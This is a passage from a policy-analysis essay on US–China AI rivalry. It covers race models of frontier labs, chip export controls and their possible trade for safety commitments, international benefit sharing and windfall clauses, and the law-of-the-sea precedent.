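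Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint becomes harder when capabilities stay hidden until firms deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem. When the risk is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, but if they cannot observe each other well, each waits for the other to stop first. Both studies model firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

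### How much of the rush comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits the motive to hurry into three parts. The first is discounting, since a lab values benefits more if they arrive sooner. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality, which means that each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The third is the contest, in which arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

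In Gan's main example, three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, where a cumulative hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe. Discounting accounts for 0.0025 of this threshold, the hazard externality for 0.005 and the contest for 0.075. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for every lab, only the discounting remains, so the labs would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025, which is about 33 times smaller.

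In Gan's model, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that best serves the labs' joint interest, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The chance is 12% if the labs stop competing for the prize but each still ignores the danger to others, and 33% if each lab counts the whole danger from its own research but still competes. Competition and disregard for the danger to others reinforce each other, so the share of the problem that each explains depends on which is removed first. Competition explains 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, 39% if it is removed second, and 65% on average.

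The contest for the prize is the zero-sum part of this race, since one lab can improve its odds of winning only by worsening those of the others. This contest also makes a deal very valuable, because when all three labs speed up together, the danger rises while their odds stay the same. A common rule spares them that danger without changing anyone's chance of winning. One lab cannot achieve the same result alone. If it slows to the agreed pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

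The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the difference falls from 65% to 44%. The model also covers labs, not states. A government can impose a common rule on its own companies, but the United States and China would have to enforce one on each other.

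### Does the first to superintelligence take all?

How hard states race depends heavily on how much they think coming first is worth. President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). The reasoning is that AI could take over the work of improving AI, so a small lead would grow and soon give the leader a decisive military and economic advantage.

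*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines an American attempt at this and lists seven challenges the project would have to overcome. These include keeping its lead, avoiding war, keeping control of its own systems, and turning better AI into a decisive advantage over other states. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. If a government had an independent 80% chance of meeting each challenge, it would meet all seven only about 21% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a state can be right that the winner would take all and still overestimate the value of racing.

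In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative but argue that superintelligence will not transform society by itself. People and organisations will need time to adapt, and the authors expect this to set the pace of change more than progress in the models. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. On this view, a state that gets a better model six months before its rival will still be working out how to use it when the rival catches up.

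The two sides disagree about whether a state can turn a lead in models into lasting power before its rival has a similar model. The answer may differ by use. An intelligence agency can use a better hacking tool without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise, so the argument from slow adoption applies better to economic growth than to cyber operations. Kapoor and colleagues themselves call for more evidence on whether AI can keep improving itself. If it can, leads could widen too fast for slow adoption elsewhere to matter much.

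If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the race is less zero-sum than Trump suggests, because coming second does less harm. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49% even without a deal. But a slower transition could make a sudden shared disaster less likely, which would leave less for a deal to prevent. The case for a bargain is therefore strongest if superintelligence is dangerous and being first brings only a moderate advantage. If being first decides everything, a bargain may still bring a large joint gain, but each side would be strongly tempted to cheat.

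### The American lead and how officials describe the risk

Recent estimates put the United States six to nine months ahead of China in AI. In September, Volz and Metz (2026) reported in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and added that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

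*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-run China Daily, makes the race look closer. It puts the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record, though a small gap in test scores is compatible with a lag of several months. If American officials rely on the lead in time and computing power while Chinese officials rely on the scores, each side could overrate its own chances, as in the example where no deal exists.

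With the contest sensitivity that Gan fitted for labs, a six-month lead would give the leader of a two-way race about a 61% chance of winning, and a nine-month lead about 66%. Both are a little below the 70% in the worked example. These odds are not literal estimates for states, but they suggest that the current lead is too small for either side to treat the outcome as settled.

Trump's speech emphasised what the winner would gain. Xi Jinping put more weight on danger when he told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. Even so, foreign policy analysts told Volz and Metz that both governments see the race as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage, and that each deeply distrusts the other. In these statements, neither leader indicated how likely he thought a disaster was or how much a deal would reduce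 the risk.

Two sides can still reach a deal when one fears disaster more than the other, but the difference affects the terms. Suppose in the worked example the follower believes racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, while the leader believes it carries only 5%, the same as under the deal. The leader then insists on at least 70% of the prize, and the follower would still concede up to about 91%. The less worried side can hold out for more, so both governments have a reason to sound less worried than they are.

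## Can access to AI chips be traded for safety commitments?

A government that fears an AI disaster more than its rival does could offer the rival something in return for being more careful. Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease the export controls that have barred sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China would commit to stronger safety measures. This would be harder than an ordinary trade of concessions because, of all the things the two governments could bargain over, chips are where one side's gain is most nearly the other's loss. China has also become less eager to buy them.

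### Why chip sales are mostly distributive

A Chinese company can use the same processors to recommend videos, train a frontier model or do work for the armed forces, so every chip adds to a rival's general capability. According to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026), Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House panel that selling China the best AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race. Anyone who shares this view puts a high weight, *k*, on the buyer's gains.

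Supply is also limited, so a chip that goes to Shanghai may be one that a customer in Texas has to wait for. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters have to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China also cannot exceed half of what American users have received. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

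Finally, the United States has no practical way to take back chips that have already been shipped, though it can refuse further shipments. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) describes a July hearing at which Representative Bill Huizenga attacked official guidance that, by his account, let Chinese companies keep advanced Nvidia chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes.

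Chip sales are still not purely zero-sum, because the seller earns money. Chips also become outdated, so a seller that withholds the next generation keeps some influence over a buyer of the previous one.

### What the two governments could exchange

The US government has already traded access to AI chips for money. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025, President Trump let the chip designers Nvidia and AMD sell to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The government's share rose to 25% for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip.

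H200 sales to China bring in little money. They made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). A 25% share of those sales would be under $225 million. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the following quarter, and its $130 billion forecast for the one after excludes China, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026). If the United States sees chip sales as a strategic danger, this money will not persuade it to allow them.

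China has a stronger offer in rare earths, the metals that carmakers, chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need for magnets and other parts. It controls their export through licences, so it can slow or resume supplies at short notice. The two sides could therefore trade rare earths for chips in small steps, with each stopping if the other does. China's leverage would gradually weaken as the buyer of its rare earths built up stockpiles and new mines opened.

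The United States could also rent out computing power without handing over any chips. Chinese companies can already rent American processors in data centres in other countries. Tech Policy Press describes a Shanghai start-up that gained access to Nvidia's advanced Blackwell systems through an arrangement in Indonesia. American lawmakers call this the "cloud loophole", but it could be part of a bargain because the data centre's owner can identify the customer, meter its use and cut it off.

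Rented access is only partly reversible, though. A customer that trains a model on the rented chips and copies it elsewhere still has the model after the access ends. Running an existing model leaves the customer with less to keep than training a new one, so a cautious seller would limit training much more tightly.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official American–Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment think tank recalls that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. The Diplomat (2024) reported that Chinese officials complained about the controls while the Americans raised possible misuse of AI, which is one of the reasons for the controls.

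So each side wanted something the other could provide, which is the usual starting point for a logroll. But the United States rejected the trade, and the two governments never held the planned second round.

In 2025 the United States and China bargained over chips, but as part of a trade war. When Trump imposed very high tariffs that April, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that China stopped rare-earth exports entirely in mid-May, after new American guidance on a chip made by the Chinese company Huawei. The controls applied to buyers in every country, so they also hurt states that were not involved in the dispute.

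Trump then decided that summer to allow some chip sales. In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a written exchange among China specialists, one contributor argues that the rare-earth cut-off had convinced Washington that Beijing had all the leverage, and that Trump then made concessions for almost nothing in return. Another thinks the risk of a new cut-off made the administration reluctant to expand chip controls. These are outsiders' readings of closed negotiations, but the timing is consistent with them. Meanwhile, Beijing was telling Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

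Trump and Xi agreed to a truce at a summit in South Korea that autumn. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), Trump agreed to lower tariffs, while China agreed to pause rare-earth controls, resume buying soybeans and crack down on the ingredients of fentanyl. Both sides suspended some export controls.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for the 25% fee. Under the rule that put this into effect on 15 January 2026, the government reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of each batch in the United States before export, and applicants must list remote users in China and seven other places.

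By the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared around 10 Chinese firms to buy the H200, but none had received any. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, played down chip controls as a topic at the summit. Trump first denied that they had come up, then said they had, and said China had not approved purchases because "they want to develop their own". The two leaders agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI.

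Deliveries began that summer. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports". Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had each received about 10,000 chips. The United States had by then cleared each company for up to 100,000.

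The United States tightened access again just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule on remote access to American chips on 16 November, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 570 chips at the January rule's maximum of 21,000 units per chip. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

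China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm remarks from both leaders but no settlement of the chip dispute. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

Since Geneva, the United States has traded chip access for revenue and used it in a wider trade dispute, but has not traded it for safety commitments.

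### Would the promise be worth the chips?

One argument for trading chip access for safety commitments is that the chip dispute hinders other cooperation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames technological competition between the two countries for impeding an international framework on AI safety and security. A concession on chips might also win more now than later. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms are steadily weakening the controls. The article does not recommend selling chips, but a government that expects to lose an advantage has a reason to trade it while the other side still wants it.

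Whether the trade makes sense depends on what the promise adds. Suppose a chip sale is worth 2 points to the United States and 10 to China. The United States would accept the sale only if *k* were below 0.2. Now suppose that certain Chinese safety measures would reduce a shared hazard, that this reduction is worth 10 points to each side, and that the measures have no downside for China. The United States should count only how much the deal raises the chance that China takes these measures.

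| Increase in the chance that China acts | US gain | Chinese gain | *k* below which the US accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 25 percentage points | 4.5 | 12.5 | 0.36 |
| 50 percentage points | 7 | 15 | 0.47 |
| 100 percentage points | 12 | 20 | 0.6 |

If China would have taken the measures anyway, the outcome for the United States is again the one in the first row. Singer thinks China is increasingly likely to take them anyway, since its leading institutions have started to invest in safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the results as similar to Anthropic's. Singer therefore wants the two governments to discuss testing as a shared interest and to reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments.

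A safety promise that no one can check is also worth little. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), another Carnegie researcher, points out that American officials cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously". Sheehan also argues that safety work takes sustained effort, so a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want only chips from the dialogue, Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away.

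Trading chips for safety commitments could backfire. If China can trade safety measures for chips, it has a reason to withhold measures it would otherwise have taken for its own protection. More chips would also help China catch up, and in the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the winner take fewer precautions.

These objections are convincing for commitments on testing and research, which states may keep out of self-interest alone. They are weaker for commitments that require a sacrifice, such as delaying a powerful model. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states can gain from a joint pause while the follower still has a reason to break it, so a side payment such as access to chips could persuade the follower to keep the pause. But states would also gain the most from cheating on this kind of commitment, and the chips would increase what a cheater could do.

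The United States could limit its losses by delivering the chips in batches, for example a tenth at a time, and checking China's compliance before each delivery. If China broke its promise, the United States would lose one batch instead of the whole order. This works only if the United States can detect a breach before the next delivery. Chips that enforce limits on their own use might one day make breaches easier to detect.

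### What self-reliance does to the offer

Chinese officials complained about chip controls in Geneva, but two years later they were restricting imports of chips that were still available to China. The research firm Trivium China, in *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026), concludes that relief from the controls is no longer a top priority for Beijing. The controls push Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which gives domestic chipmakers the customers they need to improve. Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, according to the Fudan article.

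The American terms also put China off. The Fudan article objects to the revenue share and to testing on American soil, which raises Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. It also warns against building critical infrastructure on a supply that Washington can interrupt. Any bargain over chips has this problem, because the features that protect the seller make the product worse for the buyer. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* similarly argued that the Trump administration hoped the earlier sales would keep China dependent on American technology, while China was working to end that dependence.

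China may be understating its interest in American chips to get better terms. Its companies still want computing power. Beijing asked ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland so that the chips would not displace domestic ones. Regulators also allowed shipments to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border but counts as China under American export rules. This suggests that Beijing objects less to Chinese companies using American computing power if the chips stay outside the mainland. If so, the November rule restricts a form of access that China still values, and the United States could offer to relax it.

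The goal of self-reliance may also lead China to prefer chipmaking equipment to finished chips. Trading this equipment would be even more dangerous for the United States, since one machine helps produce chips for years.

A promise not to add new controls might be worth more to China than either. Trivium China thinks Chinese officials can live with the existing controls as long as Washington does not suddenly make them much harsher. Such a promise would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up without sending China any more chips. But the American government can break it overnight, and China may feel that it did so in November.

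### Third countries

A bargain is easier with most other countries. They cannot make chips like Nvidia's, so they value access highly, and the United States does not see them as rivals for the lead in AI, so *k* is low.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a framework led by the United States and its democratic allies. The name refers to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, part of a US effort to use its nuclear lead to promote peaceful uses of the technology while limiting the dangers. Member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use tools such as export controls to stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement.

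For a country without frontier developers, safety commitments would mostly concern security. It could promise to guard its data centres, screen their customers and stop chips from being smuggled abroad. These promises are easier to check than a promise to take extreme risks seriously. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended offering the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia data centre partnerships in return for safeguards, including some to stop them from overtaking the United States in compute.

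American policy has moved between general rules and individual deals. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted all countries into tiers. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally scrapped it in November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had described the alternative as "bilateral horse-trading", with chip exports as leverage in wider negotiations. In July 2026 the administration loosened chip export controls on the United Arab Emirates. Four months later it required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a high risk of diversion. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters file monthly reports, and that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

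That is closer to pressure than to a bargain, and it has drawbacks. Chatham House warns that erratic American policy gives other countries a reason to diversify their suppliers. A data centre in Malaysia may also lose Chinese customers by complying, so the Malaysian government needs enough chips or investment to make up for the lost business.

O'Keefe's proposal could leave all its members better off but at China's expense, because it would work partly by keeping chips from states outside the club. If China can gain nothing by cooperating with the club, it has good reason to support members that evade the club's rules.

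### Which forms of access meet the six conditions?

| Form of access | Different priorities or shared hazard | Better than no deal | Acceptable relative gains | Easy to check | Timely answer to a breach | Support at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to China for safety promises | Less than in 2024 | Doubtful | No | Chips yes, promises no | No | Unlikely |
| Capped, rented compute for Chinese firms | Yes | Possibly | If the cap is low | Partly | Mostly | Doubtful |
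| No new chip controls while rare earths flow | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | For now |
| Chips for third countries that guard them | Yes | Usually | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Probably |

Of the possible deals between the two rivals, a freeze on chip controls in return for rare earths comes closest to meeting all six conditions. Each side can see whether licences are still coming and can respond within weeks. But the deal would make trade more stable without directly affecting AI safety. A safety commitment added to it would be at risk whenever the two governments clashed over tariffs.

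Renting out computing power is the most plausible way to obtain a safety commitment from China in return for access to AI chips. For example, the United States could license a data centre to serve a few named Chinese developers for a year, provided that they ran agreed safety tests on any model they trained there and reported the results. The data centre's owner could measure how much computing power each developer used, and the United States could let the licence lapse if a developer broke the terms. The licence would have to cap computing power tightly enough that a model trained before access ended would not change the balance between the two countries.

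Both governments would have trouble accepting this. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, and Democrats such as Gregory Meeks already accuse Trump of turning the controls into "a bargaining chip". China has objected to American tests on imported chips, and it would have to let its developers report on their models to an American-licensed data centre.

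## Can sharing AI's benefits win agreement?

A leading AI state could offer more than computing power in return for cooperation. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms of benefit sharing: deliberately giving other countries AI resources, access to AI systems, or part of the profits. These forms differ in what the giver loses, what the receiver can do, and how easily the giver can reverse its decision.

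| What is shared | Cost to the giver | What the receiver can do | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources: rented compute | Scarce chips tied up | Train, adapt or run models | Yes |
| Resources: chips, training, data, know-how | Scarce inputs, possibly a new competitor | Build its own systems | No |
| Access through the developer's servers | Running costs, some risk of misuse | Use models and build applications on them | Yes, at any time |
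| Access to downloadable models | Lost sales, no control over misuse | Run and modify models on its own hardware | No |
| Money | Profits or tax revenue | Spend it on anything | Future payments only |

Sharing resources gives the receiving country the most independence, but each resource is worth little without the others. A country that gets chips also needs electricity, engineers and data, and Dennis and colleagues report that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Access costs less to provide, but it can still be expensive for users. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Sharing money avoids these problems, but donors have to be willing to give it. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income.

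### Benefits as a side payment

Strategic benefit sharing means offering these benefits to bring states into an agreement. The offer might persuade countries to adopt common safety rules, or a possible competitor to slow its frontier programme so that the leader has more time for safety work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would both spread AI's benefits and monitor safeguards. Countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their safety regulation. The proposal is based on the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, in which states got help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons.

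Suppose a country would lose 4 points by following the rules and gain 1 from the lower shared hazard. It will refuse unless it also gets something worth more than 3 points. If access to a leading model is worth 6 points to the country, and the giver loses 2 by providing it but gains 5 from the country's compliance, each side comes out 3 points ahead.

The offer has to give the country something it would not get anyway. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in more than 150 countries had already downloaded open models such as Llama 2. If free models already provide 4 of the 6 points of benefit, the offer adds only 2, and joining leaves the country a point worse off.

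Besides cheap access or cash, a state asked to abandon its own frontier programme may want a say in how the leader develops and uses its most powerful systems. That is closer to sharing power than to sharing benefits, and leaders will be much more reluctant to agree to it.

### Promising a share of the winnings

The best-developed proposal for sharing profits is the windfall clause, under which AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests a scale that works like income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on any above that. A company that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

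O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, because a promise to pay in an unlikely event costs little. For a company with a 1% chance of that $5 trillion, they put the expected cost at about $649 million in present value, some 60% more than the most generous American company gave in cash in 2015. Such promises may not stay cheap for much longer. World output is now well over $100 trillion a year, so the first payments would begin at annual profits somewhat above $100 billion. Nvidia's revenue recently passed that figure in a single quarter.

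The clause could also make a race safer by giving the loser a stake in its rival's success. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Suppose two firms with the highest enmity know each other's capabilities, and the winner donates half its prize to causes that each firm values 80% as much as money it keeps. By Bova and colleagues' formulas, the risk of disaster falls from about 67% to about 45%, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.36, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

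If neither firm values the chosen causes, the clause halves both payoffs without improving safety. A version for states would therefore need a fund that both governments cared about, and Beijing would probably see little value in one that Washington ran.

Bova and colleagues suggest that nobody should owe anything until every competitor has signed. They also find that firms would rarely want to pull out once they learned who was ahead. But after the race, the winner has a new reason to break its promise to share, and it may be powerful enough to disrupt any legal case against it. This commitment problem is worse between states.

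In the earlier example, two states race for a prize worth 100 points, and the follower expects only 4 points from racing. Suppose the follower agrees to stand aside, which cuts the risk of disaster to 5%, and the leader promises it 30% of the prize. If the follower is sure it will receive its share, it expects 0.95 × 30 − 5 = 23.5 points. Even if it is unsure, it should accept as long as it thinks the chance of receiving its share is above about 32%.

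| Follower's confidence that the leader will pay | Smallest share it will accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 9% |
| 50% | About 19% |
| 20% | About 47% |
| 10% | About 95% |

The leader needs at least 43% of the prize to do better than by racing. If the follower's confidence in the leader's promise is below one in six, no promise can satisfy the follower and still leave the leader with that share.

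The leader could make its promise more believable by delivering some of the benefits early, for instance by handing over shares in its AI companies before anyone has won the race. This works less well with technology because, as Dennis and colleagues note, sharing it can narrow the gap between leader and follower and so draw in a state that would otherwise have stayed out.

### American and Chinese offers

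The United States and China are already making offers to other countries, mostly to gain influence and customers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program, now called the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Its stated goal, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, is to advance American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology.

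In November 2026 the Commerce Department selected the first 33 groups of companies for its American AI Exports Program, each offering a full package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with single deals that need not include the whole package. The program excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

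The US AI exports programme is export promotion more than benefit sharing, since the buyers pay. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Such deals also give Washington little to bargain with, because buyers need not concede anything for a product they could get without its help.

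China mainly offers other countries training and membership in a new AI organisation. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports that the organisation is outside the UN system. Eight more countries soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Xi Jinping called the organisation an answer to "the call of the Global South".

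Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, as The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* reports. Even if the places went only to the organisation's other members, each would get fewer than 30 a year. China's open models may matter more, because any country can download and keep them.

The two governments present these programmes differently. Xi talks about fairness, while David Fogel, an American commerce official, called AI exports "a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But both are courting many of the same countries, which do not have to choose between them. Indonesia, for example, helped found China's organisation and also hosts data centres full of Nvidia chips.

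This competition gets recipients better terms, but it makes sharing benefits a weaker way to secure safety commitments. Suppose access to American AI is worth 8 points to a country with no other source. The United States could demand safety measures that require the country to give up almost 8 points. If China then offers something worth 6 points with no conditions, the United States can ask for measures that require the country to give up no more than 2.

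The two leaders would therefore both gain by agreeing on minimum conditions that neither would undercut, such as security standards for any data centre that runs their most capable models. Each could then insist on the standards without losing customers. Customers might reasonably call this a cartel, so the leaders would have to limit the conditions to hazards that also threaten customers.

### Does sharing create dependence?

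In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect benefit sharing on its present course to concentrate power further in the United States and China. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but have usually not received a fair share of the resulting products. Many governments also want to build and regulate AI themselves, and access to someone else's model does not give them that ability.

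Dennis and colleagues describe two ways sharing could become coercive. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could offer generous access at first, then threaten to cut it off once hospitals, tax offices and companies relied on it.

One reply is that refusing the offer does not make a country independent, since it would probably still buy AI from the same few companies. Another is that the giver cannot easily threaten to take back some benefits, because a government can keep trained engineers, downloaded models and company shares after a quarrel.

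These replies work less well for access through a developer's servers. A country may have a good alternative when it signs, but that alternative gets worse as the country reorganises its public services around the foreign system. The giver can then demand more when the deal comes up for renewal, and a deal that began by benefiting both sides can become a dispute over who keeps the gains. A second supplier, long notice periods and the right to keep a working copy of an older model would all help.

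Some countries can insist on such terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest India as an example, describing it as the largest open market for technology giants and OpenAI's second-largest market. India could ask for the means to develop frontier systems at home as well as access to existing ones. A small country with little to offer is less likely to get such terms unless it bargains alongside others.

### The precedent on the seabed

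Governments have tried before to share the profits of a technology that hardly existed. In the 1970s, many expected companies to start mining the deep ocean floor for nodules that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The nodules lay outside any country's waters, and the United Nations had declared them the "common heritage of mankind". Only a few industrial countries had companies that could hope to mine them. Developing countries wanted part of the revenue and the means to mine for themselves.

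Nobody knew how much money seabed mining would make. Negotiators who expected large profits wanted high payments, while companies that feared small profits wanted low ones. Sebenius's *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* shows that they could agree because their expectations and their attitudes to time and risk differed.

The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea made payments depend on results. A company could choose to pay only a charge on the value of the metals, at 5% for ten years and 12% after that, or a smaller charge plus a share of its profits that rose with its rate of return. Once the company had recovered its costs, the International Seabed Authority would take 40% of profits up to a 10% return, 50% of those between 10% and 20%, and 70% of anything above that.

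If a mine cost $1 billion to develop, the Authority's profit share would be $32 million out of $80 million in a year with an 8% return, and $125 million out of $250 million in a year with a 25% return. A government that expected rich mines would therefore expect large payments, while a company that expected poor mines would expect to make small payments. The lower rates in the early years also suited companies that had loans to repay.

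Besides sharing money, the convention required private companies to sell their technology on fair commercial terms to the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, if it could not buy suitable technology on the open market. The Reagan administration objected to this compulsory transfer, among other things, and rejected the treaty. Broadus and Hoagland (1984), in *Conflict Resolution*, describe states and companies manoeuvring for mine sites both inside and outside the convention.

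A second agreement in 1994 brought in most industrial countries by giving them much of what they wanted. It dropped the compulsory transfer of technology, so the Enterprise and developing countries would have to buy it on the market or acquire it through joint ventures. It also replaced the payment schedule with general principles. The International Seabed Authority's *DSM* (2017) lists among these that rates should be similar to those for mining on land. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never ratified it.

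The promised revenue did not arrive because commercial mining did not begin. DSM Observer's *Negotiations continue over the Financial Model* (2020) quotes a 1974 forecast that starting would "probably only take a few years". Governments meanwhile went back to arguing about profits. According to DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019), African countries based their forecasts on a cobalt price nearly 30% above the next-highest estimate, while the Chinese model implied that the Authority should charge no more than 2%. The distribution of proceeds was still in dispute when Thaler's *Nothing is Agreed Until Everything is Agreed* (2022) reported on the Authority's meetings. In April 2025, Trump ordered American officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under US law, without going through the Authority.

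Unlike seabed mining during its treaty talks, AI already produces enormous revenues. Contingent payments could work for AI too, because a government that doubts AI will make vast profits should be willing to promise a large share of them. But the seabed talks also suggest that the ability to build the technology is the hardest benefit to secure. Developing countries won a treaty right to mining technology, then lost it because the treaty was worth little to them unless the states with mining companies joined.

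### Who gains from sharing

As with chips, benefit sharing most clearly leaves both sides better off when a leading AI state bargains with a country that has no frontier developers. That country may have something other than safety commitments to offer in return, such as critical minerals. By July 2026, the United States had signed more than 28 agreements on these minerals, according to IANS.

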